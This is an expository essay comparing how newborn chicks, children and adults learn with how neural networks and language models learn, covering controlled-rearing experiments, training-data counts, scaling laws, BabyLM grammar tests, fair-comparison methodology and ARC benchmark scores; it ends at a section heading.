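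In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested how much these movements matter. They asked whether transformers trained on views of one object would group new objects by shape, as chicks do, or by colour, as untrained transformers do. With free movement and 80,000 images, three of the four transformers learned to group by shape, and only the smallest did not. The transformers mostly failed when the researchers removed the head movements or made the agent jump between places without showing the views in between. Shuffling the frames also prevented them from learning shape.

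Convolutional networks handled every condition except shuffling. Their built-in spatial structure apparently made up for the missing views, so design can supply part of what a transformer has to learn from movement.

The transformers also needed help to ignore colour. In tests with video from adults' head cameras, they learned to group by shape only if the program randomly changed the colours or turned some images grey. The earlier recognition test couldn't reveal this weakness, because its two objects were the same colour. Pandey and colleagues found a more natural substitute, a filter that kept colour only in the centre of the image, roughly as the human eye does. All but the smallest transformer learned shape when the coloured centre was small, but none did when it was large. An animal inherits its eyes, so evolution could help it learn in this way without giving it any knowledge of objects.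 However, the filter was modelled on the human eye, and the theory still has to explain how chicks learn.

### Agents that had to act

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) made the comparison stricter by giving the networks virtual bodies. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, they trained 312 agents, using three learning methods, in a virtual copy of Wood's chamber. Each agent received images from a camera on its head and could move forwards or backwards and turn. After a million steps of training, the researchers tested the agents as Wood had tested the chicks, by measuring which screen they stayed near.

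| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Average time beside their own object when the other screen was blank** | 88% | 59% |
| **Share that imprinted** | 100% | 37% |
| **Share that recognised their object from new angles** | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like their training images. Even a small convolutional network had passed the test with a readout, and the results may differ partly because the agents had to approach the object as well as recognise it. Pak and colleagues rewarded the agents for finding novel input, whereas an imprinted chick seeks out what is familiar. An agent with no tendency to approach its object would fail the test even if it could recognise the object. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even if all the agents that passed had imprinted, they would make up only about one in seven of the imprinted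 agents.

Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, removed most of the motivation problem by rewarding agents directly for how much of their view the object filled. Nearly all the agents learned to approach it. Each of 35 chicks had grown up with one object turning in front of one background picture, and the new task was to recognise that object against a new background. All the chicks solved the task and none of the agents did. When the familiar object and an unfamiliar one appeared on the same background, whether familiar or new, the simplest agents did no better than chance.

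Garimella and colleagues tried bigger networks, short-term memory and a filter that responds to changes in brightness, as cells in the retina do, but none of these solved the problem. Ten times as much training made no difference either. They also gave the agents vision systems that other researchers had trained on large image collections, including Segment Anything, which is designed to outline objects. Parts of these systems separated the object from the background, but the agents still failed. The researchers suspect that the agents had useful information but didn't learn which parts of it to use.

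An agent that approaches the object earns the same reward as one that approaches the combination of object and background, because the two always appeared together in training. Neither rule can be learned over the other from experience alone, so the chicks must have had a prior that favoured one. Garimella and colleagues suggest that the chicks separate moving things from still ones, as young infants do. This result is better evidence of an inherited advantage than the first test, though the agents may have failed partly because their reward was narrow, whereas a real chick also has to find food and water and keep warm.

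### Do networks fail where chicks fail?

Two learners can reach the same average score by different means, so researchers also compare their mistakes. The chicks found some viewing angles harder, and in 2024 Pandey and colleagues found that networks that used time as a learning signal tended to have trouble with the same angles. Except for the smallest transformer, these networks agreed with the average chick at least as well as individual chicks did. The test covered only 12 ranges of angles and two objects, so many ways of seeing might produce that pattern.

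Pandey, Wood and Wood (2024), in *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, repeated with neural networks an experiment in which chicks raised with line drawings had failed to recognise objects. Transformers that learned from how images followed one another in time also failed when trained on line drawings, although they succeeded when trained on normal objects. Convolutional networks succeeded with both, which made them more capable than the chicks on this task but a worse model of them than the transformers.

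### Learning before birth

The group has recently tried to explain why a newborn's visual system is already organised. Before birth or hatching, waves of activity spread across the retina without any light. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated these waves with settings for chicks and trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of them. The early layers became sensitive to the angles of lines. The later layers became sensitive to shape, and their units came to respond to larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three features, and the untrained transformers had none.

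The researchers compared the networks' responses to lines against an idealised pattern, not recordings from newborn brains, so the resemblance is only general. Retinal waves also have no colour, which may partly explain why colour lost its influence.

They present the result as support for the view that experience, rather than genetic instruction, organises the visual system. But the waves are themselves part of what the animal inherits, which matters when comparing it with a machine. A chick develops a retina that generates its own training data, while an engineer has to write a program to generate a network's data. Learning from the waves could be one way for a small genome to produce organised wiring.

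Justin Wood goes further in his essay *Solving the origins of knowledge* (2025), published by the International Congress of Infant Studies. He proposes that core mental skills develop without innate knowledge, as a general learner adapts to its surroundings, and cites artificial fish that learned to swim in groups and artificial agents that imprinted. It is difficult for this theory to explain the chicks that understood object permanence without having seen one object hide another, though chicks do seem to need experience of slow, smooth movement to develop the ability. Samantha Wood, who works in the same group, gave inheritance a larger role in a March 2026 talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, by combining general-purpose networks with "domain-optimized bodies". This fits the finding that a retina-like filter helps a network learn shape.

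### Networks trained on video from children

Researchers cannot raise a child in a white box, but they can record a child's everyday experience with a camera the child wears. SAYCam, the best-known collection of such video, follows three children from 6 to 32 months of age, with about two hours of recording a week. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports a total of 472 hours, with 194, 141 and 137 hours from the three children.

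Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published the best-known result in *Science* in 2024. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) reports that they trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from one child by matching images with the words spoken at the time, and that the network began to connect words with the things they name. A general learning method can therefore learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of language.

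That experiment relied on hand-transcribed recordings from one child. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, used speech-recognition software to get seven times as much data, which let them repeat the work with each of the three children.

Researchers may also supply help that a child doesn't have. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) starts with 478 hours of SAYCam video and keeps 138 for training. It uses a network that can already match video with text to discard clips whose words and pictures don't seem to go together. A child hears many remarks about things that aren't in view and has to work out which ones to ignore.

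Newer projects have more video. BabyView has 863 hours from 31 children, and *EgoBabyVLM* uses it to train networks that match pictures with words and networks that generate text. Combining video from many children provides more useful training data, but the result doesn't represent what any one child saw.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* tests networks' physical understanding by showing them pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measuring how far each video departs from the network's prediction. The network is right if the impossible video departs further. Psychologists test babies in a similar way, by watching for signs of surprise. As the title suggests, video alone may not be enough to learn how objects behave.

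If a network trained on SAYCam fails such a test, it may lack something that babies inherit, or it may have missed experience that babies get. The recordings start at six months and cover only a couple of hours a week, and a baby also picks things up, drops them and puts them in its mouth. Chicks allow a closer comparison because researchers can rebuild the whole chamber for the network.

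## Should AI training data be compared with one lifetime or with all of evolution?

Researchers can't give a child and a language model the same upbringing, as they nearly can with a chick and a network in a white chamber, so comparisons usually start by counting what each has taken in. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Companies train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, the words and parts of words into which a program splits text. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times as much.

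Patel's figure for people may be somewhat high. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children are exposed to 2–7 million words a year, or 36–126 million by age 18. But an error of that size would hardly matter, because the gap is at least 50,000-fold.

Patel concludes that people learn far more efficiently than AI. The usual objection is that a child starts with the results of evolution, while a model starts with random numbers. Patel rejects this objection entirely because the genome is so small, but a short description can be enough to generate a skilled network. The comparison should include what a child inherits as a prior, though nobody knows how many words of training that prior is worth. Adding our ancestors' experience to the child's 200 million words wouldn't correct the comparison, because selection passed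 on almost none of that experience.

The two learners also end up with different abilities, so the totals alone can't show which is more sample-efficient. No adult knows as much law, medicine and programming as a leading model. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and avoids mistakes that models make. Companies have also had little reason to save data, because internet text was plentiful and they usually got more for their money by adding new text than by extracting more from the old. They chose to use trillions of tokens to train a model in everything it can do, and it may need far fewer for any one ability.

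### Learning to drive

Patel's other example is a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He writes that even if we count the teenager's 16 years of experience with the physical world, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars.

Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times those waking hours. Waymo's cars have driven around 200 million miles by themselves, which at the same speed is about 70 times those waking hours, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. These figures are only rough guides to the amount of training data, since a company doesn't have to train on every mile its cars drive.

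The self-driving car also has to be much better than the beginner it is compared with. Someone who passes a driving test after 20 hours still has a lot to learn, while the companies want cars that crash less often than experienced drivers do. Serious accidents are rare, so it takes a great many miles just to find out whether a car has reached that standard.

The networks also differ in size. The computer in recent Teslas has 16 GB of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters of four bits each. A human brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses. On the crude assumption that one synapse does about as much as one parameter, the driver's network is more than 4,000 times as large as the car's. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same level of performance, so Tesla may need some of its data only because the car's network is small.

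Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data, because the teenager also has life experience. In the fairer test he proposes, a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get 30 hours in real cars. He thinks no existing algorithm would end up driving as well as a person. If one could, he argues, someone would already have trained it this way, since that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

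Giving a brain-sized driving network 18 years of varied simulated experience would be extremely expensive. Cost is a better explanation than size for why nobody has done it. The network might be too big for a car, which would explain why nobody sells such a system, but a demonstration could use a much larger computer. Byrnes's argument relies on nobody having succeeded, so its strength depends on how seriously people have tried.

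### How much does a child see?

Most of a child's experience is nonverbal. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, estimated in a 2024 talk that a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. The table compares his calculation with a later correction, which also extends it to age 12.

| | LeCun, to age 4 | Corrected, to age 12 |
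|---|---|---|
| **Nerve fibres from one eye** | 1 million | 1 million |
| **Allowance for the second eye** | × 2 | × 1.2 |
| **Data per fibre** | 80 bits per second | 10 bits per second |
| **Time awake** | 58 million seconds | 200 million seconds |
| **Total visual data** | 1,150 TB | 300 TB |
| **Training text** | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens |
| **Text at 2 bytes per token** | 20 TB | 80 TB |
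| **Visual data ÷ text** | 58 | 4 |

The biggest change is to the data per fibre. In 2006 Koch and colleagues recorded from cells in guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second through a million fibres. The second eye adds little because it sees nearly the same scene. The larger text collection reflects what developers of open models have used since LeCun's estimate. With these corrections, a four-year-old has received about 86 TB, almost the same as the text, so LeCun's result depends on the older assumptions.

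However, two bytes per token is the space that text takes up, not the information it contains. English has only about one bit of information per letter because so much of it is predictable. At four letters per token, the 40 trillion tokens contain about 20 TB of information, so the 12-year-old's total is again larger, by a factor of 15. That factor is too high because it excludes what is predictable in the text but not what is predictable in the child's surroundings, such as a bedroom that looks the same every morning.

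A count of bits doesn't measure how much a learner can use. A photograph of a printed page may take up a thousand times as much storage as the same words typed out, but it contains no more useful information. Patel instead estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses by adulthood, far fewer than the trillions that models get. Spread over 18 years of waking life, 100 billion tokens is about 260 per second. At that rate, the retina's 12 million bits per second would be about 46,000 bits per token, compared with four for a token of text. Either humans or models can therefore appear to have received more data, depending on how many bits are counted as one token.

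Patel has a better argument against the importance of this sensory data. People who are blind or deaf miss much of it, but they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same point, and adds that vision probably accounts for more than 99% of what the senses send to the brain. People blind from birth are not at an enormous disadvantage in learning, as they would be if the quantity of visual data were what made people good at it.

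Patel extends the argument to deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading, and who he thinks take in far fewer than 200 million words. This extension is weaker because signing is also language, and a child with fluent signing parents may get about as much language from signing as a hearing child gets from speech.

The best reply to the argument about blindness is that a blind child still learns about the physical world by touching, listening and moving. The child learns that objects have shapes, stay where they are put and fall when dropped. A model that has only read about these things may be missing something important, even though a blind child learned it from a small fraction of the data a sighted child receives. So experience outside language may help people learn, but the number of bytes doesn't measure how much it helps. A fair count would also include the pictures and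 video that companies use to train many of their models.

### Would a bigger network need less data?

By Patel's rough figures, the brain has 100 trillion synapses and a leading model about 5 trillion parameters. Perhaps people need less data simply because their networks are larger. Patel tests this idea with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this one in 2022 to a large set of language models:

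L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the third is from limited data. The exponents α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28.

Patel starts from a compute-optimal model, one with the lowest possible error for the computation spent on training it. That computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer can make the network 1% larger and use 1% less data at the same cost. The larger network reduces the size term by α percent of its value, and the smaller data set increases the data term by β percent of its value. In a compute-optimal model these two effects cancel out:

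α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, or 0.82 times. Suppose the data term is 0.100 and the size term 0.082. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 0.182 before the model is any worse than it was. The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

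Patel rounds this to 10. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants in 2024, and their exponents give a factor of about 7. Even an infinitely large network would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 6,000-fold.

The factor is larger for models that are small relative to their training data. Such models are common because small models are cheaper to run. If the size term is *r* times the data term, the factor is (1 + *r*)^(1/β). Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. With the 2022 constants, the factor is about 12 for the 70-billion-parameter model and about 55 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Size matters more for these models than Patel's figure implies, but still not nearly enough.

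The calculation is sound for the kind of network the formula describes, but it is harder to apply to people. It holds the error in predicting internet text constant, and language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years. No amount of data would bring a person to a leading model's error, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many times more efficient people are. It does show that current networks, even if enlarged, could not reach their present performance with only 200 million words of training data.

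Byrnes doesn't believe the brain is something like an enormous language model, because brains keep learning throughout life, plan ahead using a model of the world, and have circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. He accepts that it could be one in principle, which would explain both the brain's efficiency and why nobody has matched it.

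### Practice that needs no new data

Planning may explain part of the gap. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict the results of its actions, then uses those predictions to test sequences of actions without carrying them out. It can therefore get much more practice than its real experience alone would provide. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. It also went back over its recorded games as its predictions improved. It beat the standard human score in 15 of 26 games.

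The system's results varied widely between games. In Asterix it scored about 62,000, compared with 8,500 for the human players, but in Private Eye it scored 100 and the humans scored nearly 70,000. Most of its worst results were in games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time to find any. People can guess that a key opens a door before being rewarded for trying it, so some of their advantage in these games comes from what they already know.

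Byrnes doubts that a count of training experience should leave out imagined practice. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and similar games, played about 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still want to know about the 40 million. A person replaying a chess game in memory isn't paying attention to their surroundings, so for people, imagined practice mostly replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

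I would be too simple to treat either count as the correct one.

Which count matters depends on what is scarce. For a company that trains robots, real hours are expensive and simulated ones are cheap, so a program that learns from two real hours is a large improvement. Byrnes's count is more informative for comparing learning algorithms, although brains also appear to replay experiences during sleep, when replay displaces little new input.

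### Learning one more skill

Patel's strongest objection is that even if pretraining is only catching up with evolution, that would not explain why a model that has finished pretraining needs so much data for each additional skill. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading instructions. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

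In-context learning is the obvious reply. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how models pick up a writing style, a notation or a software project's conventions from a handful of examples, often about as efficiently as people. After reading the manual, a model can start using a programming language it has never seen. But the model doesn't retain what it learns this way, so the essay compares its state to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones. It also compares the notes that developers let models save to the diaries such patients rely on.

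According to *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, in-context learning adapts a model quickly and with little compute, but usually can't improve it as much as changing its parameters can. Similarly, people who study a programming language for a year become much better at it than people who just consult the manual. For now, models make that kind of progress mainly through the data-intensive training that Patel describes.

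Patel's evidence for how much data AI models need is indirect, however. Companies hire experts as long as the improvement is worth the money, and Patel notes that they can spread the cost over billions of conversations. Their spending shows what is profitable, which may be well above the minimum the models need. A direct test would give people and pretrained networks the same new task and the same examples. *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics* (Huber, Mast and Wichmann, 2024) compared people with networks in supervised learning, where the learner is given the right answers. The networks matched people's data efficiency but were slower to generalise what they had learned to new cases. This partly supports Patel, though the gap was far smaller than a million-fold.

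Models need a lot of data to develop in-context learning. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on 100 million words are not reliably capable of it. The paper cites evidence that in-context learning depends on induction heads, which form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. These are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the input and copy what came next. That amount of training is 12 to 25 times as many words as Patel's adult has encountered. If in-context learning is the fair counterpart to human learning, a model needs more than a lifetime of text to develop it, which is a reason to count some of pretraining as the counterpart to evolution. But five billion tokens is only a two-thousandth of ten trillion, so most of the training data must serve some other purpose.

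### Skills too recent for evolution

Sutskever separates inherited preparation from the ability to learn by considering how long our ancestors have needed a skill. They have needed to see, hear and move for hundreds of millions of years, so he thinks there is a strong case that evolution helps us a lot with these. He remembers being excited about cars at five, and believes he could already recognise them well enough to drive. Young children spend most of their time at home and see little variety, so he suspects that much of this ability came from evolution.

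Mathematics and programming are too new for natural selection to have prepared us for them. Sutskever reasons that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, people may "just have better machine learning, period". He also includes language, but with less confidence. Language is his weakest example, because children learn to talk without lessons and our ancestors were talking long before anyone did algebra.

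The inference is doubtful because a new skill can rely on abilities that evolved for other purposes. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet practised readers all use much the same small region of the visual cortex to recognise words. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that reading takes over circuits that evolved for recognising objects and faces. Programming may likewise draw on much older abilities, such as planning a sequence of actions or tracking where things are. Someone could then learn to program quickly because of an inherited prior, even though none of their ancestors wrote a program.

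Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk fluently and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever takes this as a sign that evolution built emotions into the way people judge how well things are going. He also thinks a learner driver improves without a teacher's marks because of such an inner sense. If he is right, evolution helps people learn even skills as recent as driving.

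Fast learning may also depend on earlier experience. Meister (2022), in *Learning fast and slow*, considers two explanations for why animals learn some things almost at once. The brain may already represent the world in a way that suits the task, either because the genome specifies that representation or because the animal has slowly built it up from its surroundings. A student who learns calculus in a few months, for example, has already had 17 years to build such a representation.

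It isn't clear that people learn these subjects quickly, either. Children study mathematics at school for a decade, and many adults still struggle with algebra. Sutskever compares two imaginary students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does very well after 100. He expects the second to have the better career. He thinks models are like the first, only more so, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. The comparison fairly describes how unevenly models generalise, but the second student had many years of school before those 100 hours.

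One way to test whether people's advantage comes from priors or a better learning algorithm is to see whether they lose it when a task fits none of their expectations. People do become much slower at video games when researchers remove familiar cues, which suggests that priors explain much of the advantage. Mathematics is harder to test, because anything that helps with algebra, chess and programming alike would be so general that we could call it either a prior or a better learning algorithm. The difference would still matter to engineers, because more or better pretraining might provide a general prior, whereas somebody would have to invent a better algorithm.

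### Learning grammar from 100 million words

Researchers can limit a language model's training data to roughly what a child gets. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited teams to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 contest, which adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

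The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The cats by the door are asleep" and "The cats by the door is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model it considered, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and combining several people's answers raises the score to 96%. On 6 May 2026, the best English score in the new multilingual contest was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

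Much larger models have little or no advantage on this kind of test. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that winners of the first contest beat Llama 2, a model trained on vastly more text, in the organisers' evaluation. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries were comparable with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP but scored below both it and people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks. One lifetime is therefore a reasonable comparison for common grammar, where the gap between people and networks is a few percentage points. The trillions of additional tokens used to train larger models mostly improve other abilities.

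The results are different for rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A child who had learned to move the first one would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, and Noam Chomsky argued that they must therefore have inborn constraints on which grammars they consider. Bazin and colleagues report that a model with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, scored only 65% on a test of such constructions after training on 10 million words. It was barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

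Bazin and colleagues write that by the age of five, children have heard around 50 million words and process syntax much as adults do. The estimate of 2–7 million words a year gives a lower total of 10 to 35 million. They conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted nor confirmed Chomsky's argument. A network might fail to learn something from 50 million words because it lacks an inborn grammar, or just because it is a worse learner than a child.

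The models also have some advantages that children lack. Most go through their training text several times, and since 2025 the rules have allowed the equivalent of ten passes. Teams may choose their own text as well. A third of GPT-BERT's training data came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by another AI model, which had learned from far more than 100 million words. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's data was speech from conversations with children.

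In other ways the models have less to work with than a child, who hears most words from people who are looking at or doing something. Adding pictures has not yet made up for this. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that none of the entries trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own models. The kind of language the models get also seems to matter little. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words had the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that networks and children learn differently, since there is evidence that children learning English benefit more from speech addressed to them than from speech they overhear.

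## What must be equal in a fair test of animal and machine perception?

Even if a person and a machine had learned from the same data, a test could favour one of them for reasons that have little to do with what they learned. Babies, for example, have poor control of their hands, so they may drop their favourite toys even if they know the toys will fall. When psychologists show them puppet shows, they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on something, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

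The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) uses this example in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* to argue that researchers should separate what a system knows, its competence, from what it does on a particular occasion, its performance. Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. For example, a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

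Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is much better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak.

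Performance can also overstate competence, as when a student cheats in an exam. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to explain away successes and hardly ever to excuse failures. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin that allows for both: a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". What counts as appropriate matters a great deal, because a researcher who keeps changing the conditions until a machine succeeds could credit it with almost any capability.

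### Limiting the machine, limiting the person or changing the task

Firestone's first remedy is to give the machine a human limitation. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person looks at a screen through imperfect eyes. This difference matters for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them, often so slightly that people see no change. Some of the alterations are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Many researchers nevertheless took adversarial examples as proof that networks process images quite differently from people.

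Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes to images that would still fool them. To make these networks label a cat as a dog, the changes had to add features that also look doglike to people. People who saw the altered cat only briefly tended to call it a dog.

Researchers can also limit people in the way that machines are limited. Some networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person might describe the same picture as grey bars on a swirling background, but the network can only give a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on that list, the participants agreed with the network more often than chance. This shows that part of the apparent difference came from the permitted answers, although agreement above chance is a low standard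 and doesn't show that the picture looks the same to both.

Identical conditions can make a test unfair. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give water to rats and money to adults, because a rat has no use for money. Using the same images for people and neural networks can also be unfair if the images were chosen by testing only one of them. Ullman and colleagues used patches of photographs chosen in experiments on people. People's accuracy at recognising the objects collapsed when the patches shrank below a certain size, while the networks' accuracy fell gradually, which seemed to be a basic difference. But when Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

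With so many possible adjustments, a researcher might explain away any difference. Firestone describes one that he thinks no adjustment would remove. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them scored at or near chance. The limits of human eyesight can't explain the difference, because people did better. Nor can the response options, because people and networks chose between the same two answers. Researchers have since trained deeper convolutional networks to solve such problems, so the failure doesn't extend to all convolutional networks.

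### Recognising distorted photographs

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and three networks on photographs with 12 kinds of distortion, such as noise and low contrast. Each person saw a photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a meaningless pattern that stopped them from examining it further. People were more accurate than the networks with nearly every kind of distortion. Networks trained on a distortion could beat people on it, but that training hardly helped with any other. A network trained on photographs with scattered black and white dots still failed when the noise affected every pixel a little.

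By 2021 the gap in accuracy had largely closed. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with people on 17 sets of unusual or distorted images, and the best networks beat people on most sets. Some networks had trained on up to a billion images. The people saw each picture only briefly, which affects how we should read the result.

Firestone suggests that some of the original gap arose because the machines were trained on perfectly sharp images. A network trained this way may learn to rely on fine details that noise destroys. Networks with a simulated fovea, the small area of sharp vision at the centre of the human eye, do perform better on distorted images.

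Similar accuracy doesn't mean that people and networks see in the same way. Researchers check this by counting how often two observers are both right or both wrong about the same picture, then allowing for coincidence:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If a person and a network are each right on 80% of pictures and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so we would expect them to agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 74%, their error consistency is the excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess, 0.06/0.32, or about 0.19. A score of 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. In the 2021 study, people's mistakes resembled other people's much more than they resembled the networks'.

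One reason is that many networks relied more on texture than shape, and labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Training could change this too. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on images whose texture didn't indicate the object, it began to rely on shape. In 2023 ViT-22B, a Google network with 22 billion parameters, classified pictures with conflicting shape and texture by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

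### Intelligence as efficiency

None of these tests measures how much a learner needed to reach its score. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors and experience. In simplified form, the measure is an average over many tasks of

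skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalising is hard when the test differs greatly from anything the system has practised. Priors and experience are measured by how much of the information in a solution each supplies. Suppose a foal inherits 0.7 of the information it needs to walk and learns another 0.1, while a robot starts with 0.1 and learns 0.3. If they end up equally skilled at equally difficult tasks, the foal's result is divided by 0.8 and the robot's by 0.4, so the robot counts as twice as intelligent even though it learned three times as much.

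Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real animal, partly because they depend on the shortest possible description of a solution, which no general method can find. Chollet therefore designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to try to hold priors fixed instead of measuring them. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. The rules involve only "core knowledge" that people acquire very early, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals. They require no language or knowledge of a particular culture, so in principle a developer can give a machine everything a person needs.

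### Current scores on ARC

A year ago these puzzles were still hard for the programs in ARC's annual contest, which run without internet access on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best 2025 entry scored 24% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard by having copies of a language model write and test a program for each puzzle.

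ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of numbers that stand for colours, and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The agent has to discover what the numbers represent, what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it takes with the number taken by people new to the game.

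These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while a "provider adapter" also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next.

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 70.3% | 100% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. OpenAI had already found how much retained reasoning matters when it tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI's software kept the model's reasoning and condensed old material instead of dropping it.

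In Firestone's terms, losing one's reasoning after every move is a limit on performance. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the provider adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions.

Even a score of 100% leaves much of Chollet's definition unmeasured, because it counts actions within the game and omits the trillions of tokens the model trained on beforehand. Although ARC limits the priors that a puzzle requires, it can't stop a solver from bringing others.

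### Does it help to see the puzzle?

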